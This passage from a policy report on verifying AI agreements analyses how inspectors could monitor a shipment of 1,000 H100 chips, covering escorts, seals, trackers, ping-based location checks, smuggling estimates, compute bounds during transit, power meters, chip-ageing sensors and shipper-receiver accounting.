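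Ownership is also more complicated for chips than for warheads. A warhead belongs to one state, which controls the site and decides what is secret. A cloud company may own the servers while its customers own the data, and a carrier, a reseller and an insurer may be involved in moving the servers. The host may not have the right to show inspectors a customer's name, and a customer who is not a party to the agreement could object to a shutdown. Replacing customer names with code numbers would solve part of this, since inspectors need to identify chips, not clients. Some of the commercial parties also keep records that the host does not control, which can be useful.

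Some lessons apply almost unchanged. Hosts need enough trained escorts, inspectors need an office where they can work without supervision, and both sides should settle definitions before the visit. Safety rules will restrict inspectors less in a data hall than in a room with explosives, but electrical work and 103-kilogram servers still require precautions. A reluctant host could use those precautions to shorten a visit, so the agreement should set a minimum visit length and number of inspectors. The Department of Energy warned that secrets could be lost by accident merely because inspectors are present, which is a good reason to clear the packing area of everything that isn't part of the shipment.

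## Escorts, trackers and remote location checks

In the 2010 warhead exercise, Torland's hosts would not let inspectors watch the bomb in transit. An honest chip owner might also refuse, because anyone who learns the route could use it to steal $31 million worth of H100s. But if the host keeps the whole journey secret, the inspectors' only evidence is the state of the crates at facility B.

### Guarding, watching and locating

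Securing a shipment may mean preventing theft, observing the journey or knowing where the load is. Guards prevent theft, while an observer notices whether the trucks stop, who approaches them and whether anyone opens a door. A tracker reports a position, which may be correct even while someone is emptying the truck.

Suppose the host sends 20 soldiers with the two trucks. The soldiers would probably deter thieves. But they take orders from the host, so if it wanted to swap eight of the H100s on the way, they would guard the trucks during the swap. Their log of the trip would also come from the host, so an inspector who suspects the host can't use the escort or its log as evidence that no swap took place. The escort does make it harder for the host to blame bandits for missing servers.

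### How nuclear material travels by road

The IAEA's 2011 recommendations on physical protection describe how states should move their most sensitive nuclear material. In the United States, the Office of Secure Transportation moves nuclear weapons and bomb-grade material between government sites.

1. **Route approval.** The carrier writes a security plan, and the national authority approves it before anything moves. The plan should avoid areas of unrest or natural disaster, vary the times and routes, and reach as few people as possible.
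2. **Sealed vehicle.** Staff search the empty vehicle just before loading, then lock and seal it. The American office uses purpose-built trailers that delay anyone who tries to break in.
3. **Communications.** A control centre follows the convoy's position and keeps in two-way contact with it. The American centre, in Albuquerque, operates day and night.
4. **Response.** Armed guards travel with the load, and other forces stand ready to help. The American office sends armed federal agents in escort vehicles and keeps in touch with police forces along the way.
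5. **Handover.** The receiver confirms before departure that it is ready. When the load arrives, the receiver's staff check the packages, locks and seals and tell the sender.

These measures protect the state's cargo from thieves and saboteurs. Inspectors would have to take part in each one to use it as evidence about the state itself. They would have to examine the empty trucks at site A, apply their own seals, receive position data directly rather than through the host's control centre, and be at facility B before anyone opened the doors.

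The route is harder to agree on, because inspectors need to know it to recognise a detour, but a leak could help thieves. The host could wait to share it until the inspectors set off, when a leak would be of little use.

The MIRI draft would let inspectors accompany the authorities during transfers. Inspectors in a following car can see stops, visitors and open doors, but not the inside of the truck, so they still need seals. They also need a car for each truck. Otherwise, if one truck broke down, they would have to leave either that truck or the others unwatched.

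Chip companies have used escorts for their own purposes. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how employees would watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. It calls the practice expensive and open to abuse.

### The removal of Syria's chemical weapons

After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the treaty that bans these weapons, oversaw the removal with the United Nations in 2013 and 2014. Syrian forces took the chemicals by road to the port of Latakia during a civil war, and the OPCW had to keep track of loads that it couldn't always accompany.

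Russia sent trucks for the operation, the United States sent satellite locators and China sent surveillance cameras. At Latakia, inspectors checked the cargo before crews loaded it onto Danish and Norwegian ships. Inspectors could not safely reach one declared site near Aleppo, so Syrian staff filmed it with sealed cameras. The OPCW authenticated the time and place of the footage and accepted it as confirmation that the site was abandoned.

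The first load left Latakia on 7 January 2014, a week after the deadline for removing the most dangerous chemicals. The last left on 23 June, more than four months after the deadline for the rest. Syria blamed the fighting for the delays, while American officials accused it of stalling. A locator could show that a convoy had not moved, but not whether fighting or stalling was the reason.

The monitoring missed chemicals that Syria had not declared. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators for the OPCW and the United Nations concluded that the Syrian government was responsible and that the sarin had probably been made with a precursor from Syria's original stockpile. Syria denied it. In 2025, after Bashar al-Assad's government fell, the OPCW reported that more than 100 sites might need inspection.

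The declared chemicals left the country, so locators and a port check were workable even in a war. But these measures gave no information about loads that never joined a convoy. Similarly, a chip host could send 1,000 H100s to facility B under perfect escort while another 200, listed in no register, kept running somewhere else.

### How many chips smugglers divert

Most evidence about diverted AI chips comes from American export controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be more than 450 loads the size of the example shipment, or more than four a week.

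The true number could be quite different. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author of CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, told Tavenner that indictments and journalists had revealed more than ten schemes, which together set a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS have built statistical models to estimate the total, but they have to assume what share of smuggling goes undetected. The total is twice the detected amount if that share is half, and ten times if it is 90%.

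*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to look for the routes, which include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. It also examines who owns a $4.6 billion chip importer that was already under US scrutiny. Kondi works for C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks.

According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, investigators have found that smuggling typically happens in transit on established trade routes. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the IAPS report on verifying chip exports, told Transformer that the chips usually reach Malaysia or another third country legally. A shell company or distributor there relabels them, sends them on to China and disappears. Loads range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

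An escort on the first leg of such a trip would see nothing wrong, because the chips arrive at the destination listed in the paperwork. In the example shipment, inspectors monitor the destination, which removes this opportunity for diversion as long as they count the chips on arrival. An exporter selling to a warehouse abroad has no inspectors there.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

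### Trackers in server shipments

Reuters reported in August 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers were likely to divert. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* adds that the tracking covered only selected shipments under investigation. Reuters could not establish how many there were or which agencies took part, though it named the Commerce Department's export control bureau, Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI as possible participants. Dell said it did not know of any government trackers in its shipments, and NVIDIA said it does not install secret tracking devices in its products.

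According to Reason, the authorities need a warrant or the company's consent to track a private shipment, and with a warrant they don't have to tell the company.

A hidden tracker suits a criminal investigation because the suspects may lead investigators to the buyer. Under an agreement between states, the host would insist on examining everything that inspectors attached to its crates, so it would know where every tracker was. A tracker that the host knows about can still be useful, but it has to withstand attempts to defeat it.

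Most trackers work out their position from satellite signals such as GPS and report it by radio. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts GPS accuracy at about 3 to 100 metres, enough to tell whether a truck has turned off the motorway. It also warns that anyone can fake the signals with equipment costing about $200. The host could use a small transmitter beside the tracker to make it report the declared route while the truck sat in a warehouse. The host could also remove the tracker and drive it to facility B in another vehicle.

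Sealing the tracker to the crate makes removal harder to hide, though a metal crate may block the tracker's signals unless the antenna is outside. Faked signals are harder to deal with, but a motion sensor inside the crate would help because its readings during an eight-hour stop should differ from those during eight hours of driving. An inspector following the truck by car would notice a detour immediately.

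Trackers also lose their signal for ordinary reasons. If a truck travels at 80 kilometres an hour and its tracker reports every ten minutes, one missed report leaves a gap of about 27 kilometres between known positions. The two sides should decide before departure how long a silence can last before inspectors treat it as a possible diversion. They could allow longer silences in known tunnels, within limits.

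### Measuring distance by signal delay

A chip that is running and connected to a network can also help show where it is. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) considers signal delay the most promising basis for checking its location. The method uses "landmark" servers, whose locations the inspectors know.

1. A landmark sends the GPU a fresh challenge, and the GPU returns a signed answer, as in attestation.
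2. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
3. Other landmarks repeat the measurement. Each gives a maximum distance, and the GPU must be somewhere inside all the resulting circles.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Since the signal has to go both ways, each millisecond of delay allows the chip to be up to 100 kilometres away. If a landmark received a reply after 1.2 milliseconds, an inspector could conclude that the chip was within 120 kilometres. Radio travels about 1.5 times as fast as light in fibre, so a cautious inspector would allow 180 kilometres.

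A host can delay a reply but can't send it faster than light, so it can make a chip seem farther from a landmark than it is, but not nearer than the physical limit allows. The method is weaker if the verifier estimates distance from typical internet delays, which include congestion and indirect routes. IAPS points out that a host with its own "dark fibre", meaning cable that carries no other traffic, could then reply faster than expected and make a distant chip look close. Using the strict physical limit avoids this error but leaves a larger circle in which the chip could be.

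A delay check can only place a chip within a large circle. IAPS gives a precision of about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on how it is calculated. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's figure of about 20 miles, or 32 kilometres, at best. An unexplained delay of a third of a millisecond is enough to move the limit that far. Trucks can cover well over 1,000 kilometres in 48 hours, so a delay check might distinguish site A from facility B, but not facility B from a data centre in the next town.

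A signed reply to a location check shows only that someone used the right key. A host that extracted a chip's key could reply from a permitted location while the chip ran elsewhere, which is partly why Tee and Happel proposed GPU fingerprints.

Cost should not be a serious obstacle. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that worldwide coverage would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total, a year. Renting existing servers might be cheaper, and a demonstration on H100s rented servers in Google's cloud. But NVIDIA's monitoring service supports signed answers only on newer chip generations, so inspectors would need a separate arrangement for the 1,000 H100s.

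#### Silence on the road

Avellar and Grunewald found in 2026 that delay checks offer limited visibility during shipping and warehousing, before deployment. For the example shipment, this gap in visibility would last from when staff switched off the servers at site A until someone connected them at facility B. If the servers went straight into the vault, the gap could last for years.

While chips are in transit, a remote location check cannot distinguish an H100 in a sealed crate from one that a smuggler is running on a private network, because neither replies. Inspectors can narrow the search by setting a deadline for the chips to come online. If all 1,000 chips were due online at facility B by noon on the third day and eight did not reply, inspectors would know which eight to look for. Those eight might be in a server that a technician had not finished connecting, so a missing reply is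 a reason to inspect but does not prove diversion.

Inspectors who already work inside facility B can plug their own computer into a server, so they don't need to estimate its distance. Delay checks are more useful for sites that inspectors seldom visit.

### Five methods and ten million scenarios

CSET's researchers compared five kinds of location check for American export enforcement: physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, methods that use the networks a chip connects to, and measuring signal delay, which CSET calls ping-based verification. The researchers judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

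Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough. The researchers then simulated more than ten million scenarios, estimating the cost of these two methods and how many diverted chips each would detect. Tavenner reports that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. CSET still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads, and acknowledges that ping-based checks have serious limitations.

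The simulation strongly supports trying ping-based checks first in export enforcement, because the ranking held under so many combinations of assumptions. It can't show how often real smugglers would defeat them. Its measure suits export officials with a small budget, who want the most leads for their money. It is a poor fit for a treaty transfer, where inspectors receiving 1,000 declared chips want to account for every one, including those that are switched off.

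Avellar and Grunewald similarly suggest using delay checks first, then sending inspectors or asking for video when a result looks odd. They consider on-site visits effective but too costly to be routine. Video is cheaper but easier to stage, and a host might use AI to create a false feed. They also see export enforcement as a chance to test these methods before an international agreement depends on them.

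### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's own monitoring

The United States may soon make some of these checks compulsory. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, describes this as his first sign of support for them. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that only Scott's approval was still needed. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill.

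As Faisal describes the act, the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent overseas. The committee text that Rehman quotes would give the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The text covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it would apply to a move between two data centres in Malaysia but not between two in Texas.

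Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the act, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Delay checks might be enough to show the country, but inspectors under an agreement would need to know which building each chip is in.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to a request to confirm his account. Foster also plans a stricter bill that would require an advanced GPU to have a verified licence before it could connect.

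NVIDIA has begun requiring some customers to accept monitoring. Bloomberg reported in early November 2026 that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to register with NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require the service for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes how the service estimates location from server data and signal delay.

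NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. Voltgrid News notes that the company has not said when the new requirement begins, which chips it covers, or what happens to a customer that refuses. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. Those visits matter for H100s and for chips that have not been unpacked.

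### Covering the 48 hours

For the example shipment, inspectors could ride with the load the whole way, check it occasionally, or rely on devices. In each case they would first put the 27 seals on the crates and trucks, because even a full escort can't see inside them. The estimates below exclude the sealing and the identity checks at both ends, which are the same in each case.

| Method | Vehicles besides the two trucks | Inspectors on the road | Inspector-hours of monitoring |
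|---|---|---|---|
| Full escort | 2 cars and a minibus | 8 | 192 |
| Spot observation, three one-hour visits | 1 car | 2 | 6 |
| Seals with trackers | None | None | About 4 |

The estimate for full escort assumes that a car follows each truck with two inspectors awake in it, so that one can get out at a stop while the other keeps watching. They work 12-hour shifts, and the relief team sleeps in the minibus. For the trackers, the estimate allows two minutes to fit or remove each of 27 devices, plus a share of a monitoring desk that covers 20 shipments at once.

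Spot checks are much more likely to catch long stops than short ones. If the host parked the trucks for eight hours to run the chips, three visits at random times would have a 42% chance of finding them there. They would have about a 3% chance of catching a half-hour stop to swap a server. The host could also wait until a visit ended before starting, so inspectors should sometimes return within minutes. Inspectors would need a tracker to find the convoy, and if the trucks were not where the tracker showed them, they would have caught the host faking the tracker's signals.

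Full escort is the most expensive option, but it costs little compared with the value of the cargo. At $100 per inspector for every hour away, including sleep, the eight inspectors would cost $38,400, or about 0.12% of the load's value. Moving a million chips in loads this size would take 16,000 inspector-days, not counting journeys home. That is about 73 people working 220 days a year, a smaller inspectorate than the IAEA's.

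Against thieves, the host's guards and a tracker should be enough. If the suspect is a company, seals with trackers and an occasional surprise visit would be a sensible minimum, since the company would have to defeat the devices without knowing when an inspector might appear. If the suspect is a state that controls the roads and can fake satellite signals across a whole district, the extra $38,400 pays for the only observers on the journey who don't work for the host.

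## Showing that a chip was not run on the way

Running an H100 for a day leaves its serial number, key and fingerprint unchanged, so no identity check at facility B can reveal that the host used the chips for a forbidden job on the way. Seals cover only the time the chips spend sealed. If inspectors enrol the chips at site A on a Friday but don't seal the crates until Monday, the host can use the chips over the weekend, and the inspectors at B will still find every seal intact and every record in order.

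The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires chips to be off when inspectors cannot tell whether a facility is using them for prohibited work. Inspectors or approved devices must continually verify that the chips stay off, and the draft leaves the choice of devices to the treaty's technical body. Verifying that chips stay off during a 48-hour journey is the same problem on a smaller scale.

### The most that 1,000 H100s can compute in 48 hours

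Inspectors who know only how long they lost sight of the chips can still calculate the most work the chips could have done. The MIRI draft puts an H100's speed at 989 trillion operations a second in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. Real training jobs reach only part of that speed, and the draft's notes treat 50% as realistic but optimistic. For the example shipment, the bound is:

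1,000 chips × 989 × 10¹² operations per second × 0.5 × 172,800 seconds ≈ 8.5 × 10²² operations

The draft sets three thresholds for training. The table shows how long 1,000 H100s would take to reach each at 50% utilisation, in FP16 and in FP8, an 8-bit format that doubles the chip's speed.

| Threshold (operations) | What the draft requires above it | Time in FP16 | Time in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
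| 10²² | Approval and monitoring of the training run | 5.6 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10²³ | No further training of models that predate the agreement | 56 hours | 28 hours |
| 10²⁴ | No training run at all | 23 days | 12 days |

A host can't avoid the thresholds by using lower-precision numbers, because the draft counts either the FP16 equivalent or the total operations in the format used, whichever is higher. The format matters most for the middle threshold, which 1,000 H100s could reach in 48 hours in FP8 but not in FP16. To set a limit that no job could exceed, inspectors would need to assume both FP8 and 100% utilisation, which gives 3.4 × 10²³ operations.

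One secret run of this size would probably not produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues write that models trained with about 10²² operations have so far appeared harmless, and that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴. But a host may move many loads, and Scher and Thiergart warn that a state can divide one large job into smaller ones that run in sequence or in parallel. If the host saved its progress on a drive and continued with the next shipment, 12 loads each running for the full 48 hours would reach 10²⁴ operations in FP16.

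The acceptable gap may also shrink over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued and negotiators lowered the thresholds to match, the 5.6 hours in the table would fall to about 1.9 hours after one year and 12 minutes after three.

These thresholds apply only to training. A host could instead use the interval to run an existing model, and the draft sets no limit on operations for that use. The time bound would still cap how much work the model did, but inspectors could not use the thresholds to judge whether that amount mattered.

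### Power, cooling and time to unpack

To run the servers, the host needs power, cooling, racks and a network. An eight-H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the whole shipment needs about 1.3 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart point out that an owner can show that chips are not operating by keeping them without these things, for example stacked on a table. Crates in an ordinary truck are similar evidence. A diesel generator large enough for the whole shipment would fill a shipping container, so inspectors who examined the empty trucks would notice one.

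The host would therefore need a suitable building near the route. Ansari describes how electricity data and infrared images can reveal large computing sites, but knows of no published study of how often power monitoring wrongly identifies AI training. A building that used 1.3 megawatts for less than a day could also look like a factory working an extra shift.

The host does not have to run every chip, either. Fifteen servers running for all 48 hours in FP16 would reach 10²² operations, and so would eight in FP8. Eight servers need only about 80 kilowatts, and many small factories already have that much power.

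Unpacking takes time, which lowers the bound. Suppose driving takes 20 of the 48 hours, and ten pairs of technicians are waiting in a building with racks and cables ready. If each pair needs 20 minutes to install a server, unloading and installing all 125 takes about five hours. Starting and testing the system takes another hour, and disconnecting, repacking and loading the servers, at about 20 minutes each, takes another four. That leaves 18 hours for computing, enough for 3.2 × 10²² operations in FP16 or 6.4 × 10²² in FP8.

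At 50% utilisation, this means the host could not reach the middle threshold even in FP8, but it could still pass 10²². Doubling the number of technicians would raise the bound by only a quarter, since most of the stop is already spent computing. In shorter stops, the host would get more computing done by leaving some crates closed. With about 70 servers, it could reach 10²² in FP8 during a stop of about 11 hours.

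All these figures assume that the host can get past the seals, which would take more time. A host that had fitted racks and power inside the trucks would avoid the unpacking, so inspectors have another reason to look inside the trucks before loading.

Secrecy would also depend on the 20 technicians. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among its layers of verification. It describes them as simple to set up, but says their effect is uncertain because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

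### Shipping parts separately

Inspectors can make the chips harder to run by sending some of the parts in another convoy, ideally ones that the host can't easily replace.

Power supplies are quick to remove, but a prepared host could keep spares at the stop. Network cards are also easy to buy, and removing them would limit training more than other uses. A server working alone for 48 hours could perform about 6.8 × 10²⁰ operations in FP16, a fifteenth of the lowest threshold, but it could still run any existing model that fits on eight chips.

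Separating the accelerators from the rest of the server would be a stronger obstacle. Staff could remove the trays that hold the eight modules and send them to facility B, then ship the remaining parts from site A only after the trays had arrived. To run all 1,000 chips on the way, the host would need 125 matching servers without accelerators, and a purchase of that size would be hard to explain. However, it could hide eight or fifteen spare servers much more easily, and those might be enough to reach 10²².

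This precaution would require staff to handle every tray two more times, with some risk of damage. Inspectors at B could not check the chips' signed answers until the second convoy arrived and someone had reassembled the servers. Each convoy would also need its own approval, seals and custody records. For a journey with a full escort, the added protection is probably not worth it. The precaution makes more sense if the suspect is a state that refuses an escort.

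### Usage logs in current chips

An H100 already measures much of what inspectors want to know. Ansari, drawing on an analysis by RAND, an American research organisation, lists counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic between chips. But NVIDIA built these counters for debugging, and users read them through firmware, so an inspector reading them at facility B would have to trust software that the host had controlled for two days.

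Many of the readings are also lost after a restart. The GPU's energy counter resets when the driver reloads, so it cannot show how much energy the chip used between A and B. NVIDIA's nvidia-smi manual describes a lifetime count of memory errors that does persist. If that count rose during the journey, someone must have run the chip. Inspectors would learn little from an unchanged count, because a healthy chip can easily run for two days without an error.

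Elsewhere in the server, storage drives count their hours of operation, and the management controller logs when someone switches the machine on. The host could keep use off the drives' counters by running the servers with other drives, and could perhaps edit the controller's log. These records might reveal use by a careless company. Against a state, only a log that shows use is strong evidence, because a log that shows no use could have been edited.

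*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* proposes measuring GPU activity with timing and memory tests that don't rely on trusted firmware. These tests only detect what a GPU is doing while they run, so a chip that had run all night and then stopped would look idle.

#### Power meters and idle chips

A meter on the power cable works independently of the host's firmware, but it measures energy rather than operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work such a meter could miss. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so a cheater can run the declared work in the most energy-efficient way and use the saved energy for undeclared work.

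They took these measurements on A100s, the NVIDIA generation before the H100. In the worst case, a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the chip could do in its declared format over the same period. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster format. In a practical test, they hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run could. Extra checks and assumptions, such as re-running the declared work and assuming the kind of hidden work is known, lowered the theoretical limit to 0.059.

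Inspectors watching a vault would care most about chips that are switched on but supposedly idle. An idle A100 drew between 62.9 and 96.2 watts, depending on what it had done just before. After allowing for measurement error, Kimpson and colleagues treat 41.2 watts as uncertain. The cheapest hidden operation cost 0.51 trillionths of a joule, and the chip's rated FP16 speed is 312 trillion operations a second. Their formula then gives the share of capacity that could hide behind idle power:

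41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 10⁻¹² × 312 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.26

That quarter is a generous upper limit, because the operations that used the least energy only multiplied zeros. The share falls to about 5% with the energy use that Kimpson and colleagues measured for part of a real language model. They took their readings from the chip's own counter, and they expect an external meter to leave more uncertainty.

Unplugging the servers removes this problem, because an inspector then only has to confirm that no power reaches them. Servers in facility B's vault should therefore be unplugged rather than left idle. The time inspectors log for identity checks should count as use.

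#### Meters that the host could not edit

Future chips could keep more trustworthy records. One design that Ansari describes would scatter up to 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each tracking an allowance that falls with every authorised computation. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it would monitor everything entering or leaving the AI chip. Ansari classes on-chip metering as still needing research, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. Makers would have to build the security blocks into new chips, but the separate processor might also help with the H100s at site A. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then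 retrofit it to existing chips.

### Ageing as a record of use

Transistors slow down with use. *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators* (2026) describes two main causes. A steady voltage traps charge in a transistor's insulating layer, and part of this damage heals when the voltage is removed. Switching drives fast-moving charge carriers into the same layer, which also damages it. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that ageing speeds up at higher voltages and temperatures, and when a transistor spends more time under stress.

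Researchers have tried to use this slowdown to catch sellers who pass off old chips as new. Their usual tool is a ring oscillator, a loop of an odd number of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The loop can never settle, so its output keeps flipping. With n inverters that each take time t to respond, its frequency is 1 ÷ (2 × n × t). As the transistors age, t grows and the frequency falls.

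A recycling sensor has two of these loops. One ages whenever the chip runs, while the other stays off and serves as a reference. The difference between their frequencies indicates how long the chip has run, but the loops also differ slightly when new, which can hide a short period of use.

Lin, Jang and Ghosh (2015), in a paper on detecting counterfeit chips, simulated ways to reduce this problem. In the basic design, the starting difference between the loops hid even a full day of use. Adjusting the loops to match at the start made one day of use detectable. They then replaced the inverters with Schmitt triggers, circuits whose delay is up to five times as sensitive to ageing. They also used transistors with a higher switching threshold and raised the voltage on the ageing loop. With all these changes, the sensor could clearly detect more than ten seconds of use.

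A one-time-programmable counter measures use more directly. It contains antifuses, tiny links that close permanently when the chip programs them. Each time the chip has run for a set period, the counter closes another link. One link for every hour of a five-year life would require 43,800 links, or about 5.5 kilobytes of memory. The counter would be as precise on an old chip as on a new one. To resist cheating, the chip would have to be designed not to run whenever the counter could not record.

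One method uses memory start-up values and needs no added circuit. *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* reports that these values could reveal whether ordinary microcontrollers had been used. *Silicon Dating* (2020) surveys the purpose-built alternatives.

| Method | Shortest use detected | Could inspectors use it on an H100? |
|---|---|---|
| Paired ring oscillators | About a month in *Silicon Dating*; a few months for an earlier sensor, according to Lin and colleagues | No, it needs a built-in sensor |
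| Paired Schmitt-trigger oscillators | More than 10 seconds, in simulations of new chips | No, it needs a built-in sensor |
| Antifuse counter | One counting period, limited by the size of the memory | No, it needs a built-in counter |
| Memory start-up values | Nine days, with error rates below 1 in 10,000 | Only if NVIDIA gave access to the values |

*Silicon Dating* reports no known systems that include hardware for detecting recycled chips. Chipmakers have built ageing monitors for other reasons, though. *Switching Frequency as FPGA Monitor* (Lanzieri, Butkowski and colleagues, 2024) mentions one in IBM's z196 processor. A similar monitor could be built into a future AI accelerator, but inspectors cannot add one to the silicon of a finished H100.

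#### Two days on a used chip

Even a built-in ageing sensor would have difficulty showing whether a chip was run on this journey. Lanzieri and colleagues studied 298 field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits users can rearrange, at a particle accelerator in Germany. They measured ring oscillators added to the chips every two hours for 280 days. The median slowdown was 0.064%. If ageing were steady, two days would account for about 0.0005%. A small difference in temperature or voltage between the readings at A and B could easily change the oscillators' speed by more than that.

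A chip ages fastest in its first days of use. Kishita, Kishida and Kobayashi (2026), in *A Model for Reproducing the Increase in Ring-Oscillator Frequency Dispersion*, ran 840 ring oscillators at 125 °C for 300 days and found that average ageing followed a power law, meaning it grew in proportion to time raised to a fixed power. If that power were 0.2, two days of use would slow a new chip more than 500 times as much as they would slow a chip that had already run for two years. The simulated ten-second sensor is therefore a good test of whether a chip is new, but not of whether a used H100 ran the previous night.

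Inspectors would also need a baseline reading from the same chip before the journey. When the accelerator's staff replaced one FPGA with another that had been used elsewhere, the frequency differed by 11.24%, about 25,000 times the slowdown expected from two days of use. A single reading at facility B would therefore mostly reflect how the chip was made and how it was used in earlier years. Inspectors could take baseline readings at site A, but they could not get readings from when the chips were new.

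Some of the ageing can also reverse. Lanzieri and colleagues found that a few oscillators had become faster after six months, possibly because a software change had reduced the stress on them. A chip that ran on the first night of the journey could partly recover before it reached B. Heating can reverse some ageing too, so a host might try to speed up the recovery by heating the chip.

Testing many chips together would reduce random errors. *Detection of fraudulently recycled integrated circuits* proposes a sensor that responds to the lasting damage from switching, and reports that in simulations a random sample of 130 chips was enough to identify a used batch. If the 1,000 H100s had suitable sensors, averaging their readings could reveal a change too small to see in one chip. Averaging would not correct an error that affected every chip, such as one caused by a colder room at B. If the host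 had run only eight servers, including the other 936 chips would make the average change smaller and harder to detect.

### A proof or a bound

To prove that the chips did not run in transit, inspectors must show that nobody had the chance to run them. This requires an unbroken record of where the servers were and what power sources were available to them, and the proof is only as strong as the seals and observations behind it. If part of the record is missing, inspectors cannot fill the gap with readings from an H100 at facility B.

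When part of the record is missing, inspectors can set an upper limit on the computation the chips could have done. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which an owner shows that its chips have too few unexplained hours for a violation. An agreement could include transport in those accounts by treating every unobserved hour as an hour of use. At 50% utilisation, the example load would add 3.6 × 10²¹ FP8 operations per unobserved hour. A running total would also prevent a host from spreading one large job over many journeys.

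Suppose inspectors lose sight of the trucks for four hours. Based on time alone, they would count 1.4 × 10²² operations against the host, which is above the lowest threshold. If they also allow for the time needed to unpack and repack the servers, the same crew could run only about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, using around 20 of the servers. The smaller figure is reasonable if inspectors had examined the trucks and knew the servers were still in their crates. Otherwise they should use the larger one. A host that objects can avoid this next time by letting inspectors travel with the load.

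## Matching the sender's and the receiver's records

When the trucks arrive, facility B lists what it has received, and inspectors can compare that list with site A's list of what left. This is the easiest check of the journey, because a computer can do it in seconds and nobody has to open a crate. The result can mislead inspectors, though, since records often differ even when both sites are honest, and dishonest sites can coordinate their lists so that they match.

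### Counting chips and weighing uranium

Item accounting means counting separate objects, such as servers or nuclear fuel assemblies. Bulk accounting means weighing or measuring material that doesn't come in separate pieces, such as uranium powder.

In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) defines two gaps that such accounts can reveal. The shipper-receiver difference is the quantity the sender states minus the quantity the receiver measures. If the sender of a drum of uranium oxide states 100 kilograms and the receiver measures 95, the difference is 5 kilograms. Material unaccounted for is the gap between one site's books and its own stock at the end of a period:

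material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose facility B starts a quarter with 4,000 chips, signs for 1,000 from site A without counting them, and sends 40 away for destruction. It should then have 4,960. If it counts only 4,952, eight chips are unaccounted for, and B cannot tell whether they disappeared in transit or from its own vault. If they disappeared in transit, counting the delivery on arrival would have revealed the loss that day, as a shipper-receiver difference of eight, instead of weeks later.

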